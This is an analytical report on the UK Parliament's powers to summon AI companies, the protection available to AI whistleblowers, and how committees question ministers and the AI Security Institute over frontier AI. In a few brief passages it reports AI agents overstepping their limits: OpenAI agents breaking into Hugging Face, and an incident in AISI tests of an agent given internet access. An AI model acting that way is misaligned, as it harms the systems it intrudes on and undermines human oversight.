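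The Commons Committee of Privileges' draft bill would make it a criminal offence to disobey a select committee's summons. The select committee would issue a formal order, as it does now. If the person failed to comply, the Speaker could certify this to a court, which would then take over the case from Parliament. The defendant could argue that they had a reasonable excuse. If the court convicted them, it would decide the fine or prison sentence. The Privileges Committee also recommended safeguards to ensure that committees treat witnesses fairly, according to its announcement on Wired-Gov.

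The committee revised the plan after a consultation. When announcing its June 2022 report, in *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation*, it stressed that the offence would cover failure to attend or produce papers without reasonable excuse, but not unsatisfactory answers. The House would still deal with contempt in general. The bill would therefore have covered Cummings but not Myler and Crone, whose case had started the inquiry. Evans criticises the committee for avoiding this problem, though he accepts that making it a crime to lie to MPs would require courts to examine what everyone had said at the hearing.

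#### Courts and fairness

The main objection to making it a crime to disobey a summons was constitutional. A judge or jury would have to decide whether the defendant had a good reason to disobey, and might have to consider whether the committee should have issued the summons at all. An article in The Critic notes that even the committee conceded that its proposed offence would encroach on Article IX. Rozenberg did not want juries ruling on the purpose of a summons, which he considered a political question.

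A case about frontier AI could raise that question, because AISI is outside the BIST Committee's formal remit. At present, a company can complain about this only to the House. In a criminal trial, its lawyers could present the same complaint as a reasonable excuse, and a judge would have to address it.

Critics also worried about the people MPs might summon. Rozenberg gave the Committee of Privileges an example at a hearing in October 2021, according to UK Parliament's transcript. A company refuses to cooperate with an inquiry into a failing, and the committee, unsure who was responsible, summons the chief executive. He has ultimate responsibility but no direct knowledge, and the company has already disciplined and dismissed a subordinate. Members may well press him to say what the subordinate did, and the subordinate will not be there to reply. Courts have rules to protect people in this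 position, but a committee relies on its chair's sense of fairness.

Evans quotes a more practical objection from the barrister Alex Horne, who used to work for Parliament. Horne thought a committee would use its time better by holding ministers and public agencies to account than by chasing one reluctant person. This is sensible advice for most inquiries, but it is less helpful on frontier AI, where the companies make the most important safety decisions.

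#### The replies

Supporters of the bill thought committees would behave better if their powers were enforceable. A committee that knows its summons could lead to a criminal trial has a strong reason to check that the summons is fair. The bill could also require the Committee of Privileges to approve each summons in advance, and the Speaker could refuse to certify a case that seemed oppressive.

They also pointed to other parliaments. Evans says that none of those with similar statutory powers has seen a rush of oppressive summonses, which is a good answer to fears of persecution. Evans also suggests that the powers are seldom used because they work. That is less certain, because committees might also leave them unused if they were too cautious to issue orders or had few reluctant witnesses.

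The committee eventually stopped looking for a perfect solution on the role of the courts. It said the House had to choose between the status quo and legislation that accepted some judicial involvement. That seems right, because if Parliament wants someone outside it to punish a witness, it cannot expect them to do so without looking at the case.

#### What became of the bill

Labour, then in opposition, welcomed the final report on 16 June 2022, and its spokeswoman, Jessica Morden, asked Jenkin about a timetable for legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Committee of Privileges*, 2022). The government responded on 7 October, and the inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, when Parliament dissolved for the election. UK Parliament's record of the inquiry lists no further publications.

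Labour welcomed the bill but has not passed it since taking office in July 2024. Sir Chris Bryant, who had chaired the Committee of Privileges' work on it, became a minister that month. Governments have little reason to hurry, because stronger committees make life harder for them too, even if the law exempts ministers.

The offence would have made some difference to the BIST Committee in December 2026. If members ordered White to produce the METR report and she had a copy in London, she would risk a criminal conviction by refusing. Without a copy there, she would have a strong excuse, because the bill would not have extended the reach of a summons to California.

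### Scotland and Wales

The Scottish Parliament and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, already have offences of this kind. Westminster created both by statute and wrote enforcement into the law, so neither has to rely on ancient privileges.

Under the Scotland Act 1998, the Scottish Parliament can send a person a written notice to attend or produce documents. It is an offence to fail to attend without a reasonable excuse, refuse to answer a question, withhold a document covered by the notice, or deliberately destroy or conceal one. The maximum penalty is a £5,000 fine or three months in prison. Magistrates can punish similar offences under the Government of Wales Act 2006.

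These laws go further than the Committee of Privileges' bill, because they cover a witness who turns up and refuses to answer. They also give witnesses more protection, by letting them refuse to answer a question or withhold a document if they could do so in court. A lawyer can therefore keep advice to a client confidential. At Westminster, a committee can in theory override that confidentiality, but it has no usable penalty if the lawyer still refuses.

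In January 2021, a Scottish Parliament committee used the power to serve a notice on the Crown Office, Scotland's prosecution service, for documents it held. The committee was examining how the Scottish Government had handled harassment complaints against the former First Minister, Alex Salmond. The Crown Office supplied material within days. As a public body, it might have complied without a threat of prosecution, but the notice gave it a clear legal basis for handing over sensitive papers. A company worried about breaking a duty of confidence could find such a notice useful for the same reason.

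Neither the Scottish nor the Welsh Parliament could easily take over the BIST Committee's work. The Scottish Parliament can compel evidence only on subjects for which Scottish ministers are responsible, and can compel people outside Scotland only when they carry out certain public functions there. The Welsh Parliament can compel evidence on matters relevant to the functions of Welsh ministers. A committee in Edinburgh or Cardiff could ask about AI in hospitals or schools, but would have trouble justifying an order for evidence on how quickly Anthropic's research is accelerating. The people who could answer that question also work outside Scotland and Wales.

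A £5,000 fine would be negligible for a frontier AI developer, but a criminal record would matter a great deal to the British manager who received the notice, because it might affect their career and ability to travel. This makes the offence more effective than the fine alone suggests, though the person punished could be an employee who was following instructions from abroad.

### What pressure remains on an AI company

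#### Publicity

A committee can publish its letters, describe a refusal in a report, and let the public judge. *Select Committees and Coercive Powers*, a paper for the Constitution Society, observes that this shaming can be forceful because the target has no recourse. Parliamentary privilege protects the committee, so a company that thinks MPs have been unfair cannot sue them for libel and can only argue back.

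The BIST Committee has already used publicity against Anthropic, whose refusal to supply the METR report is on Parliament's website beside Byrne's reply. Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety and is preparing to sell shares to the public, so an accusation that it hides safety evidence from elected politicians could harm it more than it would harm a company that had never claimed to be careful. But investors may approve of a company that protects its trade secrets, and Facebook endured months of bad publicity over Mark Zuckerberg's refusals without changing its position.

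Publicity also becomes less effective with repetition. An empty chair made news around the world in 2018, but a third or fourth letter about redactions in a technical report will interest fewer people. A committee makes better use of a refusal by explaining which question it leaves unanswered. For instance, MPs could say that Anthropic has not let them check whether it has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

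A formal admonishment would add a vote of the whole House to the committee's criticism. But it would probably name the person who received the order rather than the executives who made the decision. Many MPs would be uncomfortable censuring the head of a London office for a choice made in California.

#### Dealings with the government

AI companies want British ministers to buy their products, consult them on regulation and welcome their investments. If ministers told a company that they expected it to cooperate with Parliament, the company would take that more seriously than a reprimand. But a committee can only ask ministers to do this.

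They have reasons to hesitate, since Anthropic withheld a model from AISI as recently as September. On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore told MPs that AISI had strong relationships with frontier developers "including Anthropic" and was still testing the most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Anthropic refused the committee's request the next day. In the refusal letter, White said the company greatly valued its partnership with the government and its work with AISI.

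There was nothing improper in that, and the work is valuable. But it gives Anthropic a reasonable answer to the charge of secrecy, which is that it lets government experts test its models. Ministers who side with the committee also risk losing early access to the next model, and a minister who must choose between that access and a redacted report for MPs will be tempted to keep the access.

#### The prospect of legislation

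Companies that oppose mandatory rules often argue that voluntary cooperation works. Each refusal weakens that argument and gives MPs an example to cite when they call for a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has said it will assess the protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against the evidence it hears, including on how companies test for safety and report incidents.

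The threat of legislation is weaker against a company that says it wants a law, as Anthropic does. Its chief executive has proposed principles for a safety law, so he would presumably not regard one as a punishment. He should worry about its content, though, because MPs who cannot see how a company measures the acceleration of its own research may set a cruder limit on the pace of that research than he would like, or give a regulator the power to demand the data.

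## How far company insiders are protected when they give evidence

A company cannot sue a witness in a British court over what they tell a select committee, even if saying it breaks a confidentiality agreement. British law protects the witness less against other kinds of retaliation, and Parliament can do very little about an American company acting under American law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta employ most of their staff in the United States and often pay them partly in shares, so many of the insiders MPs would most like to question have the weakest protection.

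The BIST Committee might invite evidence from a researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined an AI developer, left last year, and knows that managers there overruled a safety team's objection to releasing a model.

### What Article IX covers

Article IX of the Bill of Rights 1689 bars any court from questioning "proceedings in Parliament". It was meant to protect MPs from the Crown, but it also covers witnesses. In *Goffin v Donnelly* (1881), an English court held that a man could not be sued for slander over his evidence to a Commons select committee. The same rule would defeat a claim for libel or breach of confidence against a company researcher over her evidence to a committee. It would also prevent prosecutors from using that evidence to convict her of any offence, except perhaps perjury. This protection matters to anyone at AISI who has signed the Official Secrets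 Act.

The protection covers what an insider tells the committee, but if she repeats an allegation to a journalist, the company can sue her over the interview. Even briefly confirming what she told the committee can be risky. A New Zealand MP, Owen Jennings, told a newspaper that he "did not resile" from something he had said in parliament, and in 2004 the Privy Council in London held him liable for defamation.

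English judges have given some protection to witnesses who repeat their evidence outside Parliament. In 2011 Lord Triesman, who had led England's bid to host the football World Cup, told a Commons committee that members of FIFA, the sport's governing body, had sought favours in return for votes. He then referred to that evidence in an inquiry set up by the Football Association. One of the men he had accused, Worawi Makudi, sued him over what he told the inquiry and lost. The Court of Appeal thought the inquiry was closely connected to the hearing and that Triesman could have foreseen having to repeat his evidence. Repeating evidence in a television interview or podcast would be much harder to defend on those grounds.

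A committee decides whether to accept a written submission as evidence, and a witness who publishes hers before that decision does so at her own risk. A letter to an individual MP is also less safe than evidence to a committee. In 1958 the Commons voted by 218 to 213 that a letter from the Labour MP George Strauss to a minister, complaining about an electricity board, was not a proceeding in Parliament. Article IX also does not protect a witness from liability for how she obtained her documents. If the researcher copied internal files before she left, the company could sue her for that without mentioning Parliament.

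She would therefore be wise to approach the committee's staff before anyone else, send her material only to them, and afterwards refer reporters to the published transcript.

### Punishing a witness

Article IX restrains courts, but an employer can sack someone without going to court. In 1891 John Hood, a stationmaster, gave evidence to a Commons committee about railway workers' long hours. His employer, the Cambrian Railways Company, dismissed him, and in April 1892 the House admonished the directors responsible.

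The Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892, which is still in force, makes it an offence to threaten, punish or harm someone for having given evidence to a committee of either House, unless they gave it in bad faith. An offender can face a fine or up to three months in prison, and the court can order them to compensate the witness. The wording covers more than dismissal, so a former employee could argue that the Act applies if the company cancels her shares because of her evidence. But prosecutions under the Act are almost unheard of, and the police may be slow to investigate a complaint about cancelled shares.

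The Act deals with reprisals after someone has given evidence. The House can also treat it as contempt to use bribery, threats or quiet pressure to stop a witness from appearing. The penalties are as weak as those for ignoring a summons, but a company would find this accusation more embarrassing, because threatening a witness looks like having something to hide, while refusing to hand over a report can look like ordinary commercial caution. The company's lawyers would know this, and would probably send the researcher a polite reminder of her obligations without mentioning the hearing.

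Retaliation is also hard to prove, because employers seldom give it as a reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may well keep quiet either way.

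More dismissals followed shortly before the BIST Committee's hearing. Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026), published on 12 October. Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, who criticised OpenAI to MPs on 13 October, had both left the company in 2024. The dismissals gave current employees new reason to wonder what would happen to them if they did the same.

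### British whistleblowing law

Whistleblowing law also protects employees in Britain. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 put the main rules into Part IVA of the Employment Rights Act 1996. The National Law Review explains that these rules are part of employment law, so a whistleblower who suffers retaliation has to bring a claim against her employer, normally in an employment tribunal.

According to the government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, the worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows a type of wrongdoing listed in the Act. The list includes crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to anyone's health or safety, and the concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can take place abroad and can break a foreign law. Someone in London could therefore report that her employer had broken California's rules on frontier AI, even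 though Britain has no equivalent.

#### Risks that break no law

Much of the conduct that worries AI researchers is lawful. A developer that ignores its own safety policy may not have broken any British law, because no statute requires it to have such a policy. To be protected, a researcher who reports this would have to rely on the ground of danger to health or safety, which does not require anyone to have broken the law.

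The word "likely" would cause her difficulty, because the Act covers a danger that has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a possible breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. On that reading, a researcher who believes that a model has a one in twenty chance of causing a disaster does not believe that a disaster is likely. She could reply that a company that exposes people to a one in twenty chance of disaster is already endangering them, just as a driver who speeds past a school endangers pedestrians even without hitting anyone. That seems the better argument, but relying on it would be a considerable risk until a tribunal has accepted it.

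To be protected, an insider would have to disclose facts. Tribunals don't count a bare opinion as information, so a general statement that a company takes too many risks would probably not qualify. An account of a particular test, with a date and a result, is much more likely to qualify and is more useful to MPs.

#### Who counts as a worker

The Act covers employees, agency staff and many contractors. It can also protect former staff from retaliation by their old employer. It generally excludes volunteers and people who are genuinely self-employed, and it does not cover job applicants outside the health service. Protect, a whistleblowing charity, complains that an employer can reject an applicant for having spoken up at their last job. This could be a serious problem in frontier AI, where only a few companies do the most advanced work and a researcher who has embarrassed one of them may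 need a job at another.

Outside evaluators face a different problem. If a METR employee told MPs something Anthropic disliked, Anthropic could stop giving METR access to its data. The employee would still have a job at METR and no obvious claim against Anthropic.

A person who works abroad usually needs a strong connection with Great Britain to bring a claim. An engineer at a developer's London office would normally have one, but a researcher who has spent her whole career in San Francisco would not gain one by flying to London to testify.

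#### Telling an MP

The Act makes it easiest to report a concern to the employer. Disclosures to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, face stricter tests, including that the worker reasonably believes what she says is substantially true. MPs have been prescribed persons since 2014, but only for subjects that the official list assigns to another body. Since the UK has no regulator for frontier AI, a worker would have to fit her concern into another regulator's subject. The Health and Safety Executive's subject includes risks to the public from people's work, which might be wide enough. Members of the Lords are not on the list, so telling a peer on the Joint Committee on Human Rights is legally different from telling an MP on the same committee.

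Speaking at a public hearing is also a disclosure to the public. To be protected, the worker must not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable. She must also normally have raised the matter already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The Act relaxes these conditions for an "exceptionally serious" failure. A credible account of a model escaping its developer's control ought to qualify, but a complaint about understaffing in a safety team might not.

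If the disclosure qualifies, the Act voids any part of an agreement that would prevent it. Her confidentiality agreement would then be no obstacle in a British tribunal, but she would not know for certain that her disclosure qualified until after she had made it.

#### Bringing a claim

The government study *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* draws on evidence from the autumn of 2023, before the public dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* summarises the barriers the study identified, including the risk of breaching a non-disclosure agreement, strict time limits and tribunal delays. An employee who wants a tribunal to keep her contract running until the full hearing must apply within seven days of her dismissal, a deadline she could easily miss while looking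 for a lawyer.

Article IX might also complicate a claim based on evidence to a committee. A tribunal could note that the researcher had testified, but if the company argued that she had not believed her own evidence, the tribunal would have to examine that evidence, which Article IX forbids. Her claim would be stronger if she had also raised the same concern with her managers in writing, because a tribunal could freely examine what she wrote to them.

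### American contracts and shares

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, and it can cover true statements and public information. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong one. Those who refused risked losing vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned).

Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. He disclosed this on the forum LessWrong, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that whistleblowing laws were little use because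 many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) records that in July 2024 Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements.

Kokotajlo could criticise OpenAI in front of MPs without breaking an agreement because he had never signed one. Article IX would have done little to protect someone who had. A company that controls its former employees' shares can cancel those shares, or exclude someone from the next chance to sell, without going to a British court. The former employee would have to sue to recover the money, probably in the United States.

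An American court has no duty to apply Article IX, though it might choose to respect it. California has its own legal privilege for statements in legislative proceedings, but a witness could not safely assume that it covers statements to a foreign parliament. The Californian judge in the Six4Three case was angry that Facebook's documents had reached a Commons committee, even though the committee had ordered Ted Kramer to produce them.

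American whistleblowing laws mostly protect people who speak to American authorities. Federal law lets an employee disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of the law, but the official must be American. The main Californian statute protects reports of lawbreaking made to the government or within the company. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the statute's most important gap is that it does not protect people who report serious risks to public safety that break no law.

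California partly filled that gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the act expressly protects certain AI whistleblowers and requires some companies to set up anonymous reporting channels. But it protects only safety staff, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that a danger counts only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

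A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by covering any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI notes that it would also cover security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal a model. If it passed, an employee could be reasonably confident of protection when reporting a dangerous but lawful practice to Congress, but not when reporting it to the BIST Committee.

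American politicians currently rely on persuasion as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman at the end of October asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings that month showed the danger of letting companies regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, so he is not neutral, but the law is weak whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for those dismissals.

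A committee can give a witness in Britain some extra help by formally ordering her to attend. Confidentiality agreements often exempt disclosures that the law requires, so she could argue that she had no choice. Kramer's experience suggests that an American judge may not accept that argument, but an order is still better than an invitation for someone who expects a dispute with her former employer. The committee could issue one at her request.

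### Anonymous and private evidence

An insider who needs to avoid being identified can ask the committee to publish her written evidence without her name or to keep it confidential. The committee can also question her in private and later publish a transcript with passages removed, or publish nothing. Parliamentary privilege still protects formal evidence taken in private, but it may not cover an informal conversation with one member, so she should ask the committee's staff whether she is attending a formal meeting.

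Removing a witness's name may not hide their identity. If only six people attended a meeting at which managers overruled the safety team, the company can tell from an accurate description of it that one of the six has talked. The committee can protect the witness by making the account vaguer, but that makes it harder to check.

The company can also fairly object to evidence it cannot see. It might have a good answer, such as a second test that resolved the problem, but it cannot respond to an allegation that MPs have never put to it. Readers of the committee's report cannot judge whether the source witnessed the events, held a grudge or misunderstood what she saw. On 13 October the companies' representatives could respond to Kokotajlo and Adler because they knew who had accused them and of what.

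Private evidence is still better than second-hand evidence. Koopman reported that members heard an Anthropic employee's five per cent estimate only through a former OpenAI researcher. In a private session, they could have questioned the employee.

Private evidence is probably most useful for helping a committee decide which documents to request. MPs can order documents only if they can describe them, and an insider can supply the title of a report, the month of a meeting or the name of the manager who made a decision. The committee can then ask the company for the document without quoting its source. If the company produces it, the public can read it and nobody has to rely on an anonymous witness's account. This still carries some risk, because the company can tell from a very precise request that someone has been helping the committee.

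### The BIST Committee's finding on whistleblowers

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found "insufficient protection for whistleblowers" in the UK. This is the last of the ten gaps it identified in the country's framework for AI safety, and the report covers it in about a page. The committee made recommendations to the government on all ten gaps, and the government's reply is due in January.

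The committee can question the responsible ministers about whistleblowing without any argument over its remit, because employment law belongs to the BIST department, which the committee exists to scrutinise. Its remit over most of frontier AI is less clear, as AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office.

Ministers could improve protection somewhat without a new Act of Parliament. They could use an order to add AISI to the list of prescribed persons, with frontier AI safety as its subject. Workers could then take a concern to people with the technical knowledge to assess it. The change would also make it safer to tell an MP, because MPs are prescribed for every subject on the list. AISI might not welcome the role, because it depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and developers may be less forthcoming with a body that also receives complaints from their staff.

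Protecting disclosures about a small chance of a very large disaster would probably need primary legislation, because it means changing the types of wrongdoing in the 1996 Act. Parliament could borrow the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the American bill, which would avoid the argument over what counts as likely. The government study's *Appendices A to K* list broader ideas for reform, including more protection for British whistleblowers based overseas and an independent body that could fine employers for retaliation. Such a body could fine a developer's British subsidiary, but that would not restore shares lost by a researcher in San Francisco, whose best protection would still have to come from California or Congress.

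## How committees question ministers, regulators and the AI Security Institute

Ministers, unlike AI companies, have a duty to answer to Parliament, but a committee has less power to make ministers attend. It cannot order a member of either House to appear, and nearly all ministers are MPs or peers. Under resolutions that both Houses passed in March 1997, ministers must give Parliament accurate and truthful information, correct mistakes quickly, and be as open as the public interest allows. A minister who knowingly misleads Parliament should offer to resign. In practice, ministers come when a committee asks, perhaps after some negotiation over dates, because avoiding the committee would bring complaints from MPs of all parties.

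The resolutions do little to prevent answers that are truthful but uninformative. A minister can tell MPs that every option remains open without breaking any rule. During 2026, committees repeatedly asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether Britain could keep relying on what AI developers agree to do. His answers are a fair test of how much the duty gets ministers to tell MPs.

### Officials and the Osmotherly Rules

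Civil servants who give evidence follow Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules. Its central rule is that officials speak on behalf of ministers and under their direction. They can explain a policy and the reasons ministers have given for it, but should not reveal what they advised or whether they agree with the policy.

Ministers also choose which officials to send. If a committee asks for a particular official, the minister usually agrees, but may offer someone else or attend instead. The committee could formally order the official to attend, but the official would still be under the minister's instructions. Neither House has ever approved the guidance, but committees mostly tolerate it, perhaps because MPs who hope to become ministers would not want officials to disagree with them in public.

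There are two exceptions. A permanent secretary answers personally for how a department spends its budget, and the officials who run the largest projects answer for delivering them. Neither exception covers whether Britain should regulate frontier AI, so they did not help MPs on 13 October.

### Regulators

An independent regulator has its own legal powers and answers for how it uses them. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Information Commissioner enforces data protection law. If asked, either can tell MPs that its powers are inadequate, even if that embarrasses the government.

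The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from regulators before it questioned Narayan on 25 February 2026. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti told him that three regulators had already given evidence and that none could approve or forbid a new AI product. Narayan did not dispute this. He said that most British rules deal with harm after a product's release, and that the AI Security Institute works with developers before release.

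Chakrabarti had already asked him which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks. He cited the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decisions about people. Those conditions restrict one use of software, however simple the program, and give nobody the power to stop the release of a frontier model. When she said that, unlike with medicines, "there is not really a prior approval regime in this country", he replied that AI was more like the internet. That reasonably explains why no regulator approves every use of AI, but not why none can hold back a model that fails a test for a specific danger, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

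Regulators can speak with authority only about their own subjects. In January the UK government asked them to publish plans by May for enabling safe AI innovation in their sectors. A committee can question each regulator about its plan, but the plans may not show the gaps between regulators' remits. Chi Onwurah, who joined the February session as a guest, asked whether the government had completed the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that her committee's predecessor called for in 2023.

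Narayan said he had not seen a single review that covered AI as a whole. The one gap he described was that some AI chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and ministers were seeking powers to close it. Onwurah pressed him for other gaps, then asked several times whether every regulator had looked for them. He could not speak for regulators outside his department, so the answer was no. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that no single body co-ordinates the regulation of AI.

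At least seven times that afternoon, Narayan offered to write to the committee, often because a question concerned a colleague's work. Offering to write is usually better than guessing, but it ends the public questioning on that point, and the committee then has to chase the letter.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

Onwurah also asked in February whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. Narayan said that AISI's access to unreleased models was unparalleled, that he had seen no reason to think a different design would improve it, and that he would keep the matter under review.

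Narayan gave a fuller defence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that AISI could not force companies to hand over models before release, and asked, "Is that a satisfactory state of affairs?" Narayan replied that the law mattered less than the outcome. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a legal right to see models before release. He added that the UK was the only country outside the United States to get closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI for testing. He asked in return, "What is the rationale for switching from that mechanism to an alternative mechanism?" He did not rule out a statute at some point.

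The argument is coherent, because companies under a legal duty might supply only what the law required, and AISI would lose whatever they now share out of goodwill. But Narayan was explaining why the arrangement worked, while Maynard wanted to know what would happen if it stopped working. Byrne had already mentioned at the same session that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan called the UK's ability to see models "very tenuous". Two months later the White House asked two of the three companies he had named to hold new models back from AISI.

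Maynard then said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the safety documents published with them, and offered the committee more detail. Maynard had weakened his case earlier by wrongly saying that AISI was not testing any of these models. But Narayan's reply that AISI had carried out the tests did not resolve his later complaint that they were incomplete.

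The clearest answer came at the sixth question, when Maynard said, "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" and Narayan agreed. He added that Britain could not stop highly capable Chinese models either, since anyone can obtain them, and had to prepare for the risks because it could not contain them. He is right that a British power to block releases would have limits, but it might still be worth having if it delayed the most dangerous closed models by a few months while hospitals and banks repaired their systems.

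Narayan could answer the earlier question, which used the word "satisfactory", by describing the whole policy. Maynard asked him whether ministers could stop a release, a factual question with only two possible answers.

The same minister's answers also show how the government's view changed. In February, Narayan welcomed a shift in international discussion away from "super long-term risk" and towards harms that people already experience. In July, Maynard quoted a government report's warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan said the probability was low but that he took the risk seriously. By September, after the summer's incidents, he was warning Parliament of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it. These statements are consistent with one another, but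 a committee can reasonably ask why the policy had changed so much less than the warnings.

The Prime Minister's own appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November went further. Andy Burnham set out four principles in the exchange that Byrne published:

- Humans should be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong.
- Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
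- Independent experts, possibly working inside the companies, should check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve the public good, with powerful models kept away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne asked whether the companies would agree to this. Burnham said he had spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was necessary. In July Narayan had wanted a reason to change the voluntary system, and the Prime Minister was now citing the companies' worries as one. But he offered the principles as the start of an international conversation, which left open whether British law would require any of this.

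### What AISI can tell a committee

AISI does some of the work of a regulator, but it is part of the Cabinet Office and the Osmotherly Rules apply to its staff. Its director, Henry de Zoete, therefore speaks for ministers when he gives evidence. Former staff can speak more freely, though they must still keep official secrets. On 13 October, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, was free to criticise government policy in a way that de Zoete was not.

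Ministers also report to Parliament on AISI's behalf. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State, promised in a 2025 letter to keep both Houses informed of its work. A statutory regulator would normally have to publish its own annual report. Parliament could give AISI a similar duty and require the report to list any developer that had refused a test.

AISI can be most open about its own conduct, because it needs no company's permission to explain its own mistakes. One of the summer's incidents happened in AISI's tests, where staff had deliberately given an agent internet access. According to Narayan's September statement, AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began to monitor its tests in real time.

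AISI finds it much harder to discuss a company's model. Developers include some of its findings in the documents they publish with a new model, and AISI publishes research on general trends. But it needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models, and some details, such as a reliable way round a safeguard, would be dangerous to publish. The Osmotherly Rules allow departments to give committees sensitive material in confidence, so de Zoete could brief MPs in private if ministers agreed.

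Official statements about AISI's dealings with developers contain little information. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This could be true of AISI's work as a whole even when an important partner withholds a model, as Anthropic did in September.

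MPs also had trouble getting a meeting with AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee's July request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away. AISI was changing departments and investigating its own incident that summer, which may explain the delay. But the committee had wanted the meeting to help it finish an inquiry, and Byrne told de Zoete that public institutions should not work with Parliament this way.

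AISI gave its frankest public warning of the year in a letter that its two directors wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that these would work for more powerful systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee and published it the same day. The passages he read out covered the industry in general and named no developer. A general warning is easier for AISI to give than a verdict on one company's model, but it is less useful to MPs who want to know which company to question.

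### Letters as a tool of scrutiny

Letters suit questions that need dates, documents or knowledge from several departments, and bodies that are cautious about speaking in public. One example is the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), on frontier AI models. The centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and it can check every sentence of a written reply before MPs see it. The committee wrote on 25 June, the National Cyber Security Centre (2026) replied on 16 July, and the committee published both letters on 2 September.

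The chair usually sets a deadline but cannot penalise a minister who misses it. A letter can also arrive too late to be useful. On 8 July the employment minister, Kate Dearden, gave evidence alongside Narayan. Her letter to the committee had arrived at 3:55pm, and Byrne said members had not had time to study it before the session.

#### Onwurah's letter of 4 September

In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked four questions about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, including whether companies' voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident". Her other four questions were about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. Clifford had taken a senior job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest".

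Clifford resigned from ARIA two days after the letter. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* reported that he did not want his new job to become a distraction. Press coverage probably added to the pressure, but Onwurah's intervention had an effect before any minister answered it.

The science minister, Chris McDonald, answered the ARIA questions on 18 September, the day of her deadline. McDonald (2026) said that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, assessed the conflict under the code for board members of public bodies, and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay until 6 November under stricter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

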